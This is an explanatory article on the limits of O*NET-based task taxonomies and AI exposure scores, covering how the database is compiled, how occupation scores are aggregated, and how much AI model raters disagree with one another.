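# Can Task Taxonomies Built for Human Jobs Measure AI's Effects on the Labour Market?

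## What task taxonomies are and what they are asked to measure

A task taxonomy is a standard list that describes each occupation by the tasks its workers do. The best known is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which covers 923 occupations and contains 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Some tasks are broad, and others are as narrow as "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs". O*NET also has broader descriptions, called work activities, that many occupations share. There are about 2,000 detailed activities, 300 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. The Department compiles the database partly from surveys of workers, and job seekers use it to find work that suits them.

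Since 2023, economists, AI companies and government agencies have also used O*NET to estimate which occupations AI may affect. Some score each task by whether AI could do it, while others search chatbot conversations for signs that people already use AI for it. Both groups then add up the results by occupation. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the IMF and the World Economic Forum all rely on such figures to describe which workers AI may affect. How well the figures measure effects on jobs depends on the steps between AI being able to do a task and a worker losing a job.

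### Why economists describe jobs as bundles of tasks

By the late 1990s economists had good evidence that industries and firms with more computers also employed more graduates, a pattern they usually called skill-biased technical change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that the phrase only labelled a correlation. To find out what computers do that makes educated workers more valuable, they described work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or passing on information.

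On their definition a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that somebody has programmed. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine. Driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque was not, in 2003, because nobody could write the rules down. They put the distinction into a small model of production:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine work done by people, C is computing power, N is nonroutine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work contributes to output. R and C add together, so an employer will not pay more for a unit of routine labour than for the computing that could replace it. When computing gets cheaper, the wage for routine work falls in the same proportion. Employers buy much more computing, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable, and some workers switch to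 nonroutine tasks. Total routine work rises, but people do less of it.

To test the model, the three economists needed to know what people in each occupation did. They used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the Labor Department first issued in 1939 to help public employment offices place job seekers, and which O*NET later replaced. Government examiners had rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists chose five of these characteristics as stand-ins for routine and nonroutine work and matched the ratings to census and survey records for 1960 to 1998. Industries whose routine share of work was ten points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 points higher in computer use in 1997. Between 1970 and 1998, on a percentile scale fixed to the jobs of 1960, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and nonroutine interactive work, such as managing people, rose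 by 11.5.

Autor and his co-authors found that almost half of the estimated effect on demand for graduates came from tasks changing inside occupations whose titles stayed the same. A task list from a single year would not have shown these changes. The researchers could measure them only because the Labor Department had revised its ratings between 1977 and 1991.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed the idea into a general account of how technology changes the demand for labour. In their framework, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which lowers the demand for labour. But cheaper production can raise sales, and so the demand for workers in the remaining tasks, and new tasks can appear that people do better than machines. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they attributed three decades of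 slowing employment growth to a faster loss of tasks to machines, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) used data on 500 groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016 to estimate the effects of losing and gaining tasks. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours per person by 8.2%. A 10% gain in new tasks raised relative wages by 8.5% and hours by 26%. New tasks therefore matter at least as much for employment as lost ones, and a taxonomy of existing work cannot contain them. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no academic work that tries to predict new occupations systematically.

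Researchers who wanted to apply this theory to AI needed a list of tasks, and O*NET already had one, with ratings of how important each task is to each occupation. Only a few countries, among them Italy and Germany, regularly collect anything comparable. Using O*NET also reduces the number of judgements experts have to make, because its work activities are general enough for one judgement to cover many occupations. By contrast, Dorsey and Oppler, who proposed a method to the OECD for rating AI against human work, considered using the questions in professional certification exams. With 160 questions for each of roughly 1,000 occupations, experts would have to make 160,000 judgements, few of which would carry over from one job to another. O*NET's tasks are harder to work with than its work activities. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* that many task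 entries combine several actions, and that it is often hard to tell which of them matters in a given case.

### From a capability to a lost job

Several things have to happen before an AI system's ability to do a task costs anybody a job:

1. AI can do the task.
2. Someone uses it for that task.
3. The worker's time on the task falls.
4. The employer reorganises the job.
5. The employer wants more or fewer workers.
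6. People lose jobs, or employers never hire people whom they would otherwise have hired.

AI can translate the manuals of a firm that sells machinery abroad, but the firm may not use it because of cost, legal liability or habit. If the firm does use it, the time its translator saves is uncertain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains from generative AI at 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. The translator's job then changes, and may involve checking machine drafts or spending the spare hours dealing with customers, much as bank tellers moved from handling cash to customer service.

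Whether the firm wants more or fewer translators depends heavily on how its customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the simulated labour market of *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI ended up doing about a third of the work whatever the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. With elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grew and used both people and AI. The exact figures mean little outside the model, but AI's abilities were the same in all three cases, so a score based on those abilities could not have predicted the difference in unemployment.

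*Exposure* is how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up (theoretical exposure), or how much of it people already seem to do with AI's help (observed exposure). Theoretical exposure is based on judgements of what AI should be able to do, and observed exposure on records of actual use matched to tasks. Researchers define exposure differently. Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, while *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines exposure as the working time that current AI could save. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that there is no accepted interpretation of a high score, which might mean that the occupation will disappear, that it will change, or that its workers will need retraining.

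*Automation* is AI doing a task in place of a worker. Some studies of chatbot records instead use the word for conversations in which the user hands over a whole task rather than working through it with the chatbot. The two meanings differ because that user may be a worker who keeps the job and finishes sooner. *Augmentation* is AI helping a worker who still does the task. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tool that makes people more productive at their current tasks can lower their wages if demand for those tasks hardly grows.

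*Displacement* is workers losing jobs, hours or openings that they would otherwise have had. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe the labour market that would have existed without AI. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) uses a narrower definition, the net fall in demand for labour after all the effects have occurred. Under that definition, displacement is zero even if a hundred translators lose their jobs, as long as a hundred nurses find work.

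### How task scores become an occupation's score

Nearly every exposure score for an occupation is a weighted average of scores for its tasks:

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each s is one task's score, and each w is that task's share of the job. Mouchel and colleagues score a task 1 if a general-purpose AI system could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if doing so would require extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise.

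Suppose that a legal secretary has three tasks. Drafting letters takes 40% of the time and scores 1. Updating case files in the firm's own system takes another 40% and scores 0.5, since the AI would need a connection to that system. Receiving clients takes 20% and scores 0. The occupation's score is

E = (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.6

If AI halves the time for letters, it saves a fifth of the week, and it saves another fifth only if somebody connects it to the case files. The score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that AI will save 60% of the working week, or that six secretaries in ten will lose their jobs. The score also depends on choices that have little to do with AI. It drops to 0.5 if the three tasks have equal weights and to 0.4 if work that needs extra software counts for nothing, and it rises to 0.8 if such work counts in full. Mouchel and colleagues say that how much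 to count such work is a normative choice that no data can settle.

The weights are uncertain too, because O*NET does not record how many hours a worker spends on each task. Mouchel and colleagues estimate time shares from survey answers about how often workers do a task and how relevant it is. Other researchers weight tasks by whether O*NET lists them as core or supplemental, ask a chatbot to guess the hours, or give all tasks equal weight. These methods all assume that speeding up one task leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful in many jobs.

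### Construct validity, and three questions to ask

An instrument has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. The issue arises whenever something observable stands in for something that can't be observed directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of income as a stand-in for social status, which works fairly well for chief executives and baristas but badly for an artist with a small income and a large inheritance. In another of its examples, which caused real harm, some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting what each patient will cost, assuming that the neediest patients cost the most. But people with poor access to care cost less at the same level of illness. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, even though Black Americans are in worse health on average. Just as a cost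 forecast can be quite accurate and still be a poor guide to need, an exposure score can be right about what AI can do and still be a poor guide to who will lose work.

Validity is a matter of degree, and two kinds of evidence for it are weaker than they look. The first is agreement among raters. Dorsey and Oppler note that experts who agree may all be wrong, and that the real test is to compare their judgements with AI systems doing the work. The second is agreement between scores, which means little if the scores share inputs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, publishes a measure of observed exposure that gives zero to any task rated zero in an influential set of 2023 ratings, however often people use Claude for it. The measure and the ratings therefore agree partly because one was used to build the other.

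The four main types of instrument differ a good deal in what they observe and for whom, and in what one must assume to draw conclusions about jobs from those observations.

| Instrument | What it observes | For whom | What one must assume to get to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | A rater's opinion that AI can do a task | A typical worker in each listed occupation | That people adopt the AI, that it saves time, and that employers then cut staff |
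| Conversation log | Use of one AI product for something that resembles a task | That product's users | That those users do the job in question, and that the use saves time and lowers demand for staff |
| Payroll record | Who is employed, and at what pay | Employees of the firms in the data | That AI caused the change, and not interest rates, a slump or earlier overhiring |
| Layoff count | Dismissals | Workers whose employers report them | That the employer gives the true reason, and that hires never made can be ignored |

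Conversation logs are not records of workers, though people often read them that way. A student and a paralegal can ask a chatbot the same question about a contract. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in the notes to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, that usage measures do not directly show whether people in a given occupation used AI at work.

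The simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* gives good reason for caution about layoff counts, even though they look like the most direct evidence of job losses. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms dismissed 22 workers per run and employment fell by 21.6, but the two figures nearly matched only by coincidence. Most of the dismissed workers found new jobs, so layoffs accounted for just 8.6 of the lost jobs, while reduced hiring accounted for 13.0. With an elasticity of 4, firms still dismissed 14 people, yet unemployment barely rose, so a layoff count would have greatly overstated the damage.

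None of the four instruments covers the middle of the chain, where a worker spends fewer hours on a task and an employer rearranges the job. Researchers have to run experiments or ask workers and employers directly to learn about these changes.

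## O*NET: how the database is compiled and what it leaves out

Capability scores, and most studies that sort chatbot conversations by task, take their tasks from O*NET, so gaps, outdated entries and bad wording in the database carry over into their results. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review written for the centre that runs the database, looked closely at 19 studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O*NET.

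The Labor Department built O*NET for purposes other than measuring AI's effects. Its users include job seekers, veterans looking for civilian jobs that resemble their military ones, and job centres, which use it to code vacancies and decide which training to pay for. Its main website had more than 2.3 million visits a month at the time of its request to the Office of Management and Budget to continue collecting data (O*NET, 2024). A careers adviser mostly needs to know how a barista's work differs from a bookkeeper's, and data a few years old are usually good enough, but measuring the effects of AI requires knowing how the bookkeeper's work changed last year, and in which firms.

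The federal Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act requires the Labor Department to maintain a system that covers "skill trends by occupation and industry", and the Department names O*NET as its main way of collecting data on skills. But the O*NET sampling plan is meant to help users tell occupations apart, and does not guarantee that the data will capture all the differences between jobs in different industries. The survey's designers also did not intend it to track occupations over time, as Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) point out in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*.

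### How an entry is made

When the entry for baristas is due for an update, RTI International, the contractor that runs the survey, puts baristas in a group of 30 to 50 occupations found in similar industries, so that it can survey several kinds of worker at one workplace. It then samples workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million, favouring those likely to employ people in those occupations.

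RTI does not search every industry for an occupation's workers. A few bricklayers work for hospitals, for instance, but RTI's staff found they lost credibility when they asked a hospital about its bricklayers. A sample therefore has to cover only industries and workplace sizes that together employ at least half of the occupation's workers. The programme tested this shortcut on 18 occupations by comparing ratings at 50% coverage with ratings at 80% or more. Nearly all the differences were very small, and they fell evenly on either side of zero, so the shortcut does not seem to bias the averages.

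If a café is in the sample, an RTI employee goes through a list of up to ten occupations with the manager and stops after finding five. RTI then picks workers at random, with a limit of eight per occupation and 20 per workplace. Each worker gets one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or working conditions, along with a list of tasks for their occupation.

The baristas receive a ready-made list of tasks, such as "Prepare or serve hot or cold beverages, such as coffee", which analysts revise from time to time. They say whether each task is relevant to their job, rate its importance from 1 to 5, and report how often they do it on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task stays on the list if enough of them call it relevant. The minimum was 10% until release 29.0 and has been 25% since, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release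 4.0*.

RTI can finish the entry once it has at least 15 usable copies of each of the three questionnaires. Everyone answers the task questions, so at least 45 baristas would rate the tasks. Meisenbacher et al. put the average at 71 observations per occupation. For five-point ratings based on 15 to 25 answers, the typical 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 0.6, so an importance rating of 3.5 would have an interval of 2.9 to 4.1. One rating in twenty had an interval of plus or minus 1.1 or more. Task ratings should be somewhat more precise because more people answer those questions.

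RTI asks experts instead when an occupation is small, new or hard to reach, which is the case for about a quarter of occupations. O*NET expects this share to reach 40% by February 2027 because fewer employers and workers now answer the survey. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have been in contact with the occupation in the past six months. Each expert fills in all three questionnaires, so if the minimum of 15 responses per questionnaire also applies to experts, 15 of them can complete an entry that would otherwise need 45 workers. RTI mostly finds experts through professional associations, whose members may not be typical of the occupation.

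Analysts rate the abilities and skills that each occupation requires, because these are more abstract than tasks. A 2006 study found no clear evidence that either workers or analysts rated skills more accurately, and the programme chose analysts for practical reasons such as cost.

Analysts also link each task to one or more detailed work activities, which are grouped into intermediate activities and then into general ones. Making espresso, for example, might fall under preparing drinks, which bartenders also do, and then under a still broader activity. *Working with AI* (2025), which matched chatbot conversations to O*NET, used the intermediate level as a compromise between detail and breadth. To find out how many people do each activity, it combined O*NET with official job counts, which use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). O*NET splits some SOC occupations into finer ones,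 so the paper first had to map one set of codes onto the other, and it dropped some SOC codes for lack of data.

### Old entries and false trends

O*NET publishes updates every quarter, with the main one in the third quarter. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new task ratings for 205 occupations in August 2026. The main 2025 release had new task ratings for only 78. Updating the ratings for all 923 occupations would take four and a half years at the 2026 rate and almost twelve at the 2025 rate. The February 2026 release updated 886 occupations, but it changed their interest profiles, preparation levels and job titles, not their task ratings.

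The number of occupations with data from workers or experts rose from 853 in May 2023 to 912 in August 2026. But Meisenbacher and his co-authors found that the oldest data in release 29.1 dated from 2006. They also report that a group of epidemiologists who considered using O*NET in 2010 to estimate workers' exposure to health hazards advised against it because of weak statistical power, infrequent data collection and concepts that were easy to confuse. In 2024 the National Academies still thought the measurement of tasks "needs substantial work".

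Each occupation in O*NET has its own survey date, so the database does not describe any single year, but some researchers treat it as a yearly series. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) tracks the abilities, skills and knowledge listed for each occupation from 2011 to 2025. It finds that, within occupations, the capabilities most exposed to AI came to require more proficiency, while the more exposed occupations came to require a narrower range of capabilities overall. The paper describes O*NET as particularly suitable for such work because the programme updates it regularly. But the main 2025 release had new ability and skill ratings for only 78 occupations. Most of the others kept their ratings from the year before, so comparing the two years cannot show whether their requirements changed. When a rating does change, it may reflect everything that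 happened since the last survey, so a shift that began in 2016 can seem to coincide with the arrival of chatbots.

A change in O*NET's rules can also remove tasks from its lists, which can look like a change in the work itself. When O*NET raised the minimum relevance from 10% to 25%, the new threshold affected 466 tasks in 228 occupations that had no new task ratings.

### One entry for everybody in an occupation

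RTI asks baristas about their own jobs, but O*NET publishes one set of ratings for all baristas. Somebody who only serves coffee at a station kiosk shares an entry with somebody who also orders the stock and trains new staff. Their shared task list includes a task that 30% of baristas do but omits one that 20% do. RTI's test of its sampling doesn't measure this variation, because it compared averages, which can match however much the jobs differ. In an early version of the work-values questionnaire, people rated their occupation in general rather than their own job, because each question began "Workers on this job", according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010).

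*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses workers' own answers instead. The Skills and Employment Surveys have questioned a representative sample of British workers about every five years since the mid-1980s. In the 2023–24 round, almost 5,800 people rated how important each of up to 44 activities was to their job, from carrying heavy objects to writing long documents. The researchers had AI models estimate the probability that a language model would cut the time for each activity by at least 25%, either alone or with other software or image recognition. The models judged each activity separately for 25 broad occupational groups, because solving problems in a software firm is different from solving them on a building site. The researchers scored each job by combining these probabilities with the worker's ratings, which ran from 1 (essential) to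 0 (not at all important).

A simplified example with two activities shows what the workers' answers add. Suppose that the models put the probability at 0.8 for writing and 0 for lifting, and that two people have the same job title. One rates writing as essential (1) and lifting as not very important (0.25). The other rates them the opposite way round. If the score is a weighted average, the first worker gets

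(1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.64

and the second gets

(0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.16

An index built from O*NET would give both of them the same score.

Henseke and his colleagues found that 94% of British jobs had some exposure, 13% scored above 0.5, and none was fully exposed. They also checked the index against workers' own reports of using AI. Workers whose jobs scored one standard deviation higher were 12 percentage points more likely to use AI, and the older indices they tested added nothing significant once the score was taken into account. This is good evidence that the index measures something real, though some of the older indices came from research on earlier kinds of AI and were easy to outperform. Because the check covered only AI use, it is weak evidence about who will lose work.

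They also found that exposure rose between 2017 and 2023–24 mainly because more people worked in exposed occupations, and much less because tasks changed within occupations. If so, a fixed list of tasks would not have missed much in those years. But the survey's activities are so general that they could hide a lot of change. For example, a translator who used to write and now corrects machine drafts may still rate writing as essential.

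The researchers also report that the extra pay for exposed work fell by almost 12% from 2017 to 2023–24, and that vacancies in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than expected from earlier hiring patterns. They read both as early signs of displacement. However, the vacancy figures are broken down by occupation and area, so they lack the advantage of information on each worker's tasks, and other pressures on the same occupations could have caused the decline.

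### Vague tasks and missing work

O*NET lists preparing drinks and serving them as a single task, although they are two different jobs for a machine. Cai and colleagues found this problem so often that they split all of O*NET's tasks into 15,989 activities, each with one verb and one object, such as "Select method". O*NET's short descriptions are also hard to judge out of context. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes that AI models should rate tasks only when given evidence, such as news reports of AI in use and research abstracts. The paper also gives the models O*NET's descriptions of the working environment to limit speculation, not as evidence of exposure. It acknowledges that news reports are a noisy guide to what AI can do, but the reports are dated and readers can check them.

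Researchers drop more tasks when they select from the list. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) began with all 18,796 tasks and kept 2,131 of them, in 287 occupations. It kept a task only if an AI model classified it as doable on a computer, workers did it more than once a month, and O*NET had labelled it as core or supplementary. The label requirement probably removes some of the newest tasks, which workers have not yet rated.

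*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people who prepare and label the data that AI companies use to train their systems. Companies often send this work abroad, which partly explains why an American database lacks it. As a result, a study that uses O*NET can count the tasks AI might take from translators but has no category for the tasks it creates for people who correct its translations for training.

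O*NET has ways to catch up with changes in work. The main release of 2025 added or updated "emerging tasks" for 30 occupations, and the August 2026 release did so for 49. Its staff use job adverts to keep the software listed for each occupation up to date. They also plan to raise the number of questions about working conditions from 57 to 81, with new ones on remote work and electronic monitoring of staff. The programme can also add whole occupations, but many new occupations have no official employment figures, so nobody can say whether the new work makes up for the loss of old work.

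Updating O*NET, however thoroughly, does not correct exposure scores already calculated from it. Lund and her colleagues note that O*NET has dropped, added and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, so the exposure scores calculated that year, which are still widely used, are based on a task list that has since changed.

### American tasks in other countries

To use O*NET scores abroad, researchers need a crosswalk, a table that translates one occupational classification into another. Many occupations do not match one to one. If the American system has separate codes for legal and medical secretaries and another country has a single code for both, a researcher has to average the two scores and decide how to weight them. If one American code corresponds to two foreign ones, both get the same score even if the jobs differ.

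Lund and her colleagues describe two studies that had trouble matching American occupations to those in other countries. Humlum and Vestergaard, who studied chatbot use in Danish firms, kept only the occupations whose American and international codes matched cleanly, so the American classification limited what they could examine in Denmark. Serôdio, who studied British employment and pay, had to assume that American and British occupations were equivalent.

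Two countries can use the same occupation code for different work. Even if a country has the same code for legal secretaries, the tasks attached to it are still those reported by American secretaries, who work under American law and with American office software. Lund and her colleagues add that education and the share of people in informal jobs vary widely between regions, and that AI models, which now do much of the scoring, work less well in some languages than in others.

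Surveys of local workers avoid these problems but cover fewer places. The two main international ones, the World Bank's STEP surveys and the OECD's PIAAC, allow estimates for only 53 countries, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, and the STEP data date from the early 2010s. The British researchers had a good British survey to use, and they also scored the tasks in the OECD's 2023 survey to see whether their results held in other countries.

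### Why not use job adverts?

Job adverts are the obvious alternative. They appear every day and describe particular jobs, so they could help with both the age of O*NET's entries and the variation within occupations. Meisenbacher and his co-authors have built tools that search 155 million American adverts for O*NET tasks, skills and software, and have turned the results into monthly figures for 2015 to 2025.

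Putka and his co-authors defend O*NET against the alternative of using job adverts. One co-author, Lewis, works for the centre that runs the database, so they have an interest in it, but their argument is sound. O*NET's task ratings come from people who do the work or know it well, and the ratings go through quality checks. Employers follow no common standard when they write adverts, and they write them to attract applicants. Putka and his co-authors also found no research from the past seven years on how well adverts describe jobs.

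One of Meisenbacher's examples shows the difficulty. In an advert for a barista in Washington, the software correctly found the tasks of preparing drinks, restocking and attending training. It also found "Determine packaging requirements" and "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel", which are unlikely tasks for a barista. It missed cleaning the espresso machine, which the advert asked for. Adverts also rarely say how often a worker does each task, which O*NET does record.

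Putka and his co-authors concede that job adverts show differences within an occupation that O*NET misses, and that most of O*NET's data change slowly. They recommend adverts as one source among several, and only after checking that each contains what a proper job description should. O*NET itself now relies less purely on surveys. It lists job adverts, machine learning and AI with expert review among its sources, and in December 2025 it used a mixture of AI and expert judgement to update the work styles of 891 occupations. The task ratings still come from workers and experts. If AI models began to supply those as well, researchers who use AI models to score exposure would be relying on AI judgement for both the ratings and the scores.

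In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor asked the public how to make the database more up to date, more detailed and easier to link with other data (*Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools*, 2026). More frequent surveys would help keep it up to date, but employers and workers are less and less willing to answer them.

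## The "GPTs are GPTs" exposure scores

The 2023 ratings that Anthropic uses to rule tasks out of its exposure measure come from three researchers at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) argue that generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model ChatGPT runs on, are general-purpose technologies like printing or the steam engine. Such technologies spread through the whole economy, so the researchers needed an estimate for every occupation. Edward Felten and colleagues had earlier scored occupations by the human abilities they require. Eloundou and colleagues instead rated the tasks listed in O*NET, and later studies have reused their scores more than any others.

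### The rubric and the raters

For each task, raters had to decide whether a large language model could at least halve the time a worker needs, at equal quality. The rubric, their written instructions, asks them to picture a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best model, which could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. There are three main labels:

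- E0: the model cannot halve the time, or the result gets worse.
- E1: ChatGPT alone can halve the time, as it might for translating a text or writing code.
- E2: ChatGPT alone cannot, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would, for example by searching a company's own files.

Raters had a separate label, E3, for tasks that depend on images, but the authors merged it with E2 in all their analyses.

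The rubric's examples show that the labels reflect more than a model's abilities. Prescribing allergy medicine gets E2 because a doctor must still make the final decision, and negotiating a contract gets E2 because everyone involved would have to adopt new tools. Raters could apply these distinctions unevenly. The published scores treat authorising drug refills as fully exposed, though this also needs a doctor's decision. Anthropic (2026) considers that rating correct in theory but has not seen Claude do the task.

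Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily and they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. Henseke and colleagues adapted the rubric for their British index and lowered the threshold.

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did the rating. The authors labelled the plainly physical work themselves and hired contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. To save effort, the human raters mostly labelled O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, and the team applied those labels to the 19,265 tasks then in the database, so they usually did not know which occupation they were judging. One activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier handing over cash and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation.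 The authors had adjusted its prompt to bring its labels closer to a sample of their own.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 66% of tasks when choosing between E0, E1 and E2. They agreed on 81% of tasks about whether ChatGPT alone could halve the time (E1). However, both gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their E1 labels was just 0.22. Agreement was much stronger on whether a task had any exposure, with or without extra software. They agreed on 82% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65.

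GPT-4 and the human raters labelled mathematicians' tasks differently. GPT-4 gave every task E1, meaning that ChatGPT alone could halve the time it takes. The human labels imply this for at most 56% of the tasks, though they count every task as exposed once extra software is included. Raters also found it hard to label meetings, where several people would have to change their habits, and work such as counselling, where norms call for human judgement.

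### Three scores from one set of labels

The labels become an occupation's score in one step:

score = share of tasks labelled E1 + δ × share of tasks labelled E2

The weight δ sets how much a task counts towards exposure if a language model could help with it only through software that somebody would still have to build. "GPTs are GPTs" reports three versions of the exposure score, α, β and ζ, which set δ to 0, ½ and 1 respectively. Later studies mostly use β.

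For interpreters and translators, the human labels give an α of 76.5% and a β of 82.4%, with every task counting equally. Those figures fit a list of 17 tasks, 13 of them E1, two E2 and two E0:

α = 13/17 = 76.5%

β = (13 + ½ × 2)/17 = 82.4%

ζ = (13 + 2)/17 = 88.2%

The weight has little effect on translators' scores, because ChatGPT alone can help with most of what they do, but it has a large effect on the scores of nearly every other occupation.

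| Credit for E2 tasks | Translators | Average occupation, human labels | Average occupation, GPT-4 labels | US workers in occupations scoring about 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (α) | 76.5% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Half (β) | 82.4% | 30% | 34% | 19% |
| Full (ζ) | 88.2% | 46% | 55% | 49% |

The study's best-known result, which uses β, is that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The estimate covers the models of early 2023 and the software people then expected to build on them. It is easy to misread because β counts an E2 task as half a task. An occupation can therefore reach 50% even if ChatGPT alone could not halve the time needed for any of its tasks, as long as raters can imagine software that would do so for all of them.

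On the human labels, β averaged 47% in occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree and 10% in those that require no formal qualification. Stonemasons and dishwashers were among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks on any measure. Barbers scored fairly high, which the authors found curious and attributed to not weighting tasks by importance.

### What happens when the rater changes

Reusing the scores assumes that a different rater would have produced roughly the same ones. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by giving the same rubric and tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study, the average ranged from 14% to 51% of a job's tasks.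 One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

Lund and colleagues note that the models' results were stable for purely physical and purely linguistic jobs, and differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. A supervisor's tasks are hard to rate because they depend heavily on who is being supervised and why, which a one-line description leaves out.

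Some of the spread may come from the prompt, since instructions tuned to one model may not suit another. In 2023, a slightly different prompt lowered GPT-4's average score for an occupation from 0.33 to 0.26. Newer models may also base their scores on the abilities of newer AI, in which case part of the spread would reflect progress. But the rubric describes a model that reads 2,000 words at a time, so a rater who follows it closely has no reason to raise the score because AI has improved.

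Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach. A model could in principle rate its own abilities accurately, so circularity alone would not make the ratings wrong. The disagreement between raters is a more serious problem, because average exposure scores of 14% and 51% cannot both be right. This disagreement also affects research on jobs. In Yin and colleagues' county-level analysis, greater exposure was associated with a significant fall in employment under one rater and an insignificant rise under another.

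A different rubric can give steadier results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models rate 17,951 O*NET tasks with a rubric based on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding it for good results. The models' average scores were 29, 30 and 34 out of 100. The scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 β scores, but this fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the analysis covered only tasks that the models had not ruled out as physical. The two indices agree largely because both give physical tasks low scores. They agree much less about office work, which is where most people want to use them.

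Ratings can vary even when the model stays the same. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* reports that changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed the labels of more than 20% of tasks. When the models first read news reports and research abstracts, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. A model that reads the same articles each time will answer more consistently even if the articles are a poor guide. Better evidence of quality is that human and AI judges preferred the new label in over 72% of the cases where reading the articles changed it.

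In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin would keep the scores but asks researchers to publish a range across several methods instead of a single number.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

Even if raters agreed, we would still not know what δ should be. Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the index in November 2026 with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and kept every output so that they could recalculate the results with different weightings. Their rubric describes a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account. Each model had to split a task into two to five steps and label the task by what took most of the time, so that a small step AI does well could not decide the label.

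Their labels differed from the 2023 ones mostly on E2. The version of their index that they adjusted to match records of Claude use showed fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when E2 counted at half weight, and more when only E1 counted.

Which of two indexes shows more exposure can depend on whether E2 tasks are counted. GPT-4's labels in 2023 put 14% of tasks in E1 and 42% in E2. If a newer index put 20% in each, it would show more exposure than the 2023 labels when only E1 is counted (20% against 14%), but less when both are counted (40% against 56%).

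| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 labels | Newer index (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 20% |
| Half | 35% | 30% |
| Full | 56% | 40% |

Using the same labels, exposure seems to have risen since 2023 if E2 gets no credit and fallen if it gets half credit. The two indices would be equal at an E2 weight of about 0.27.

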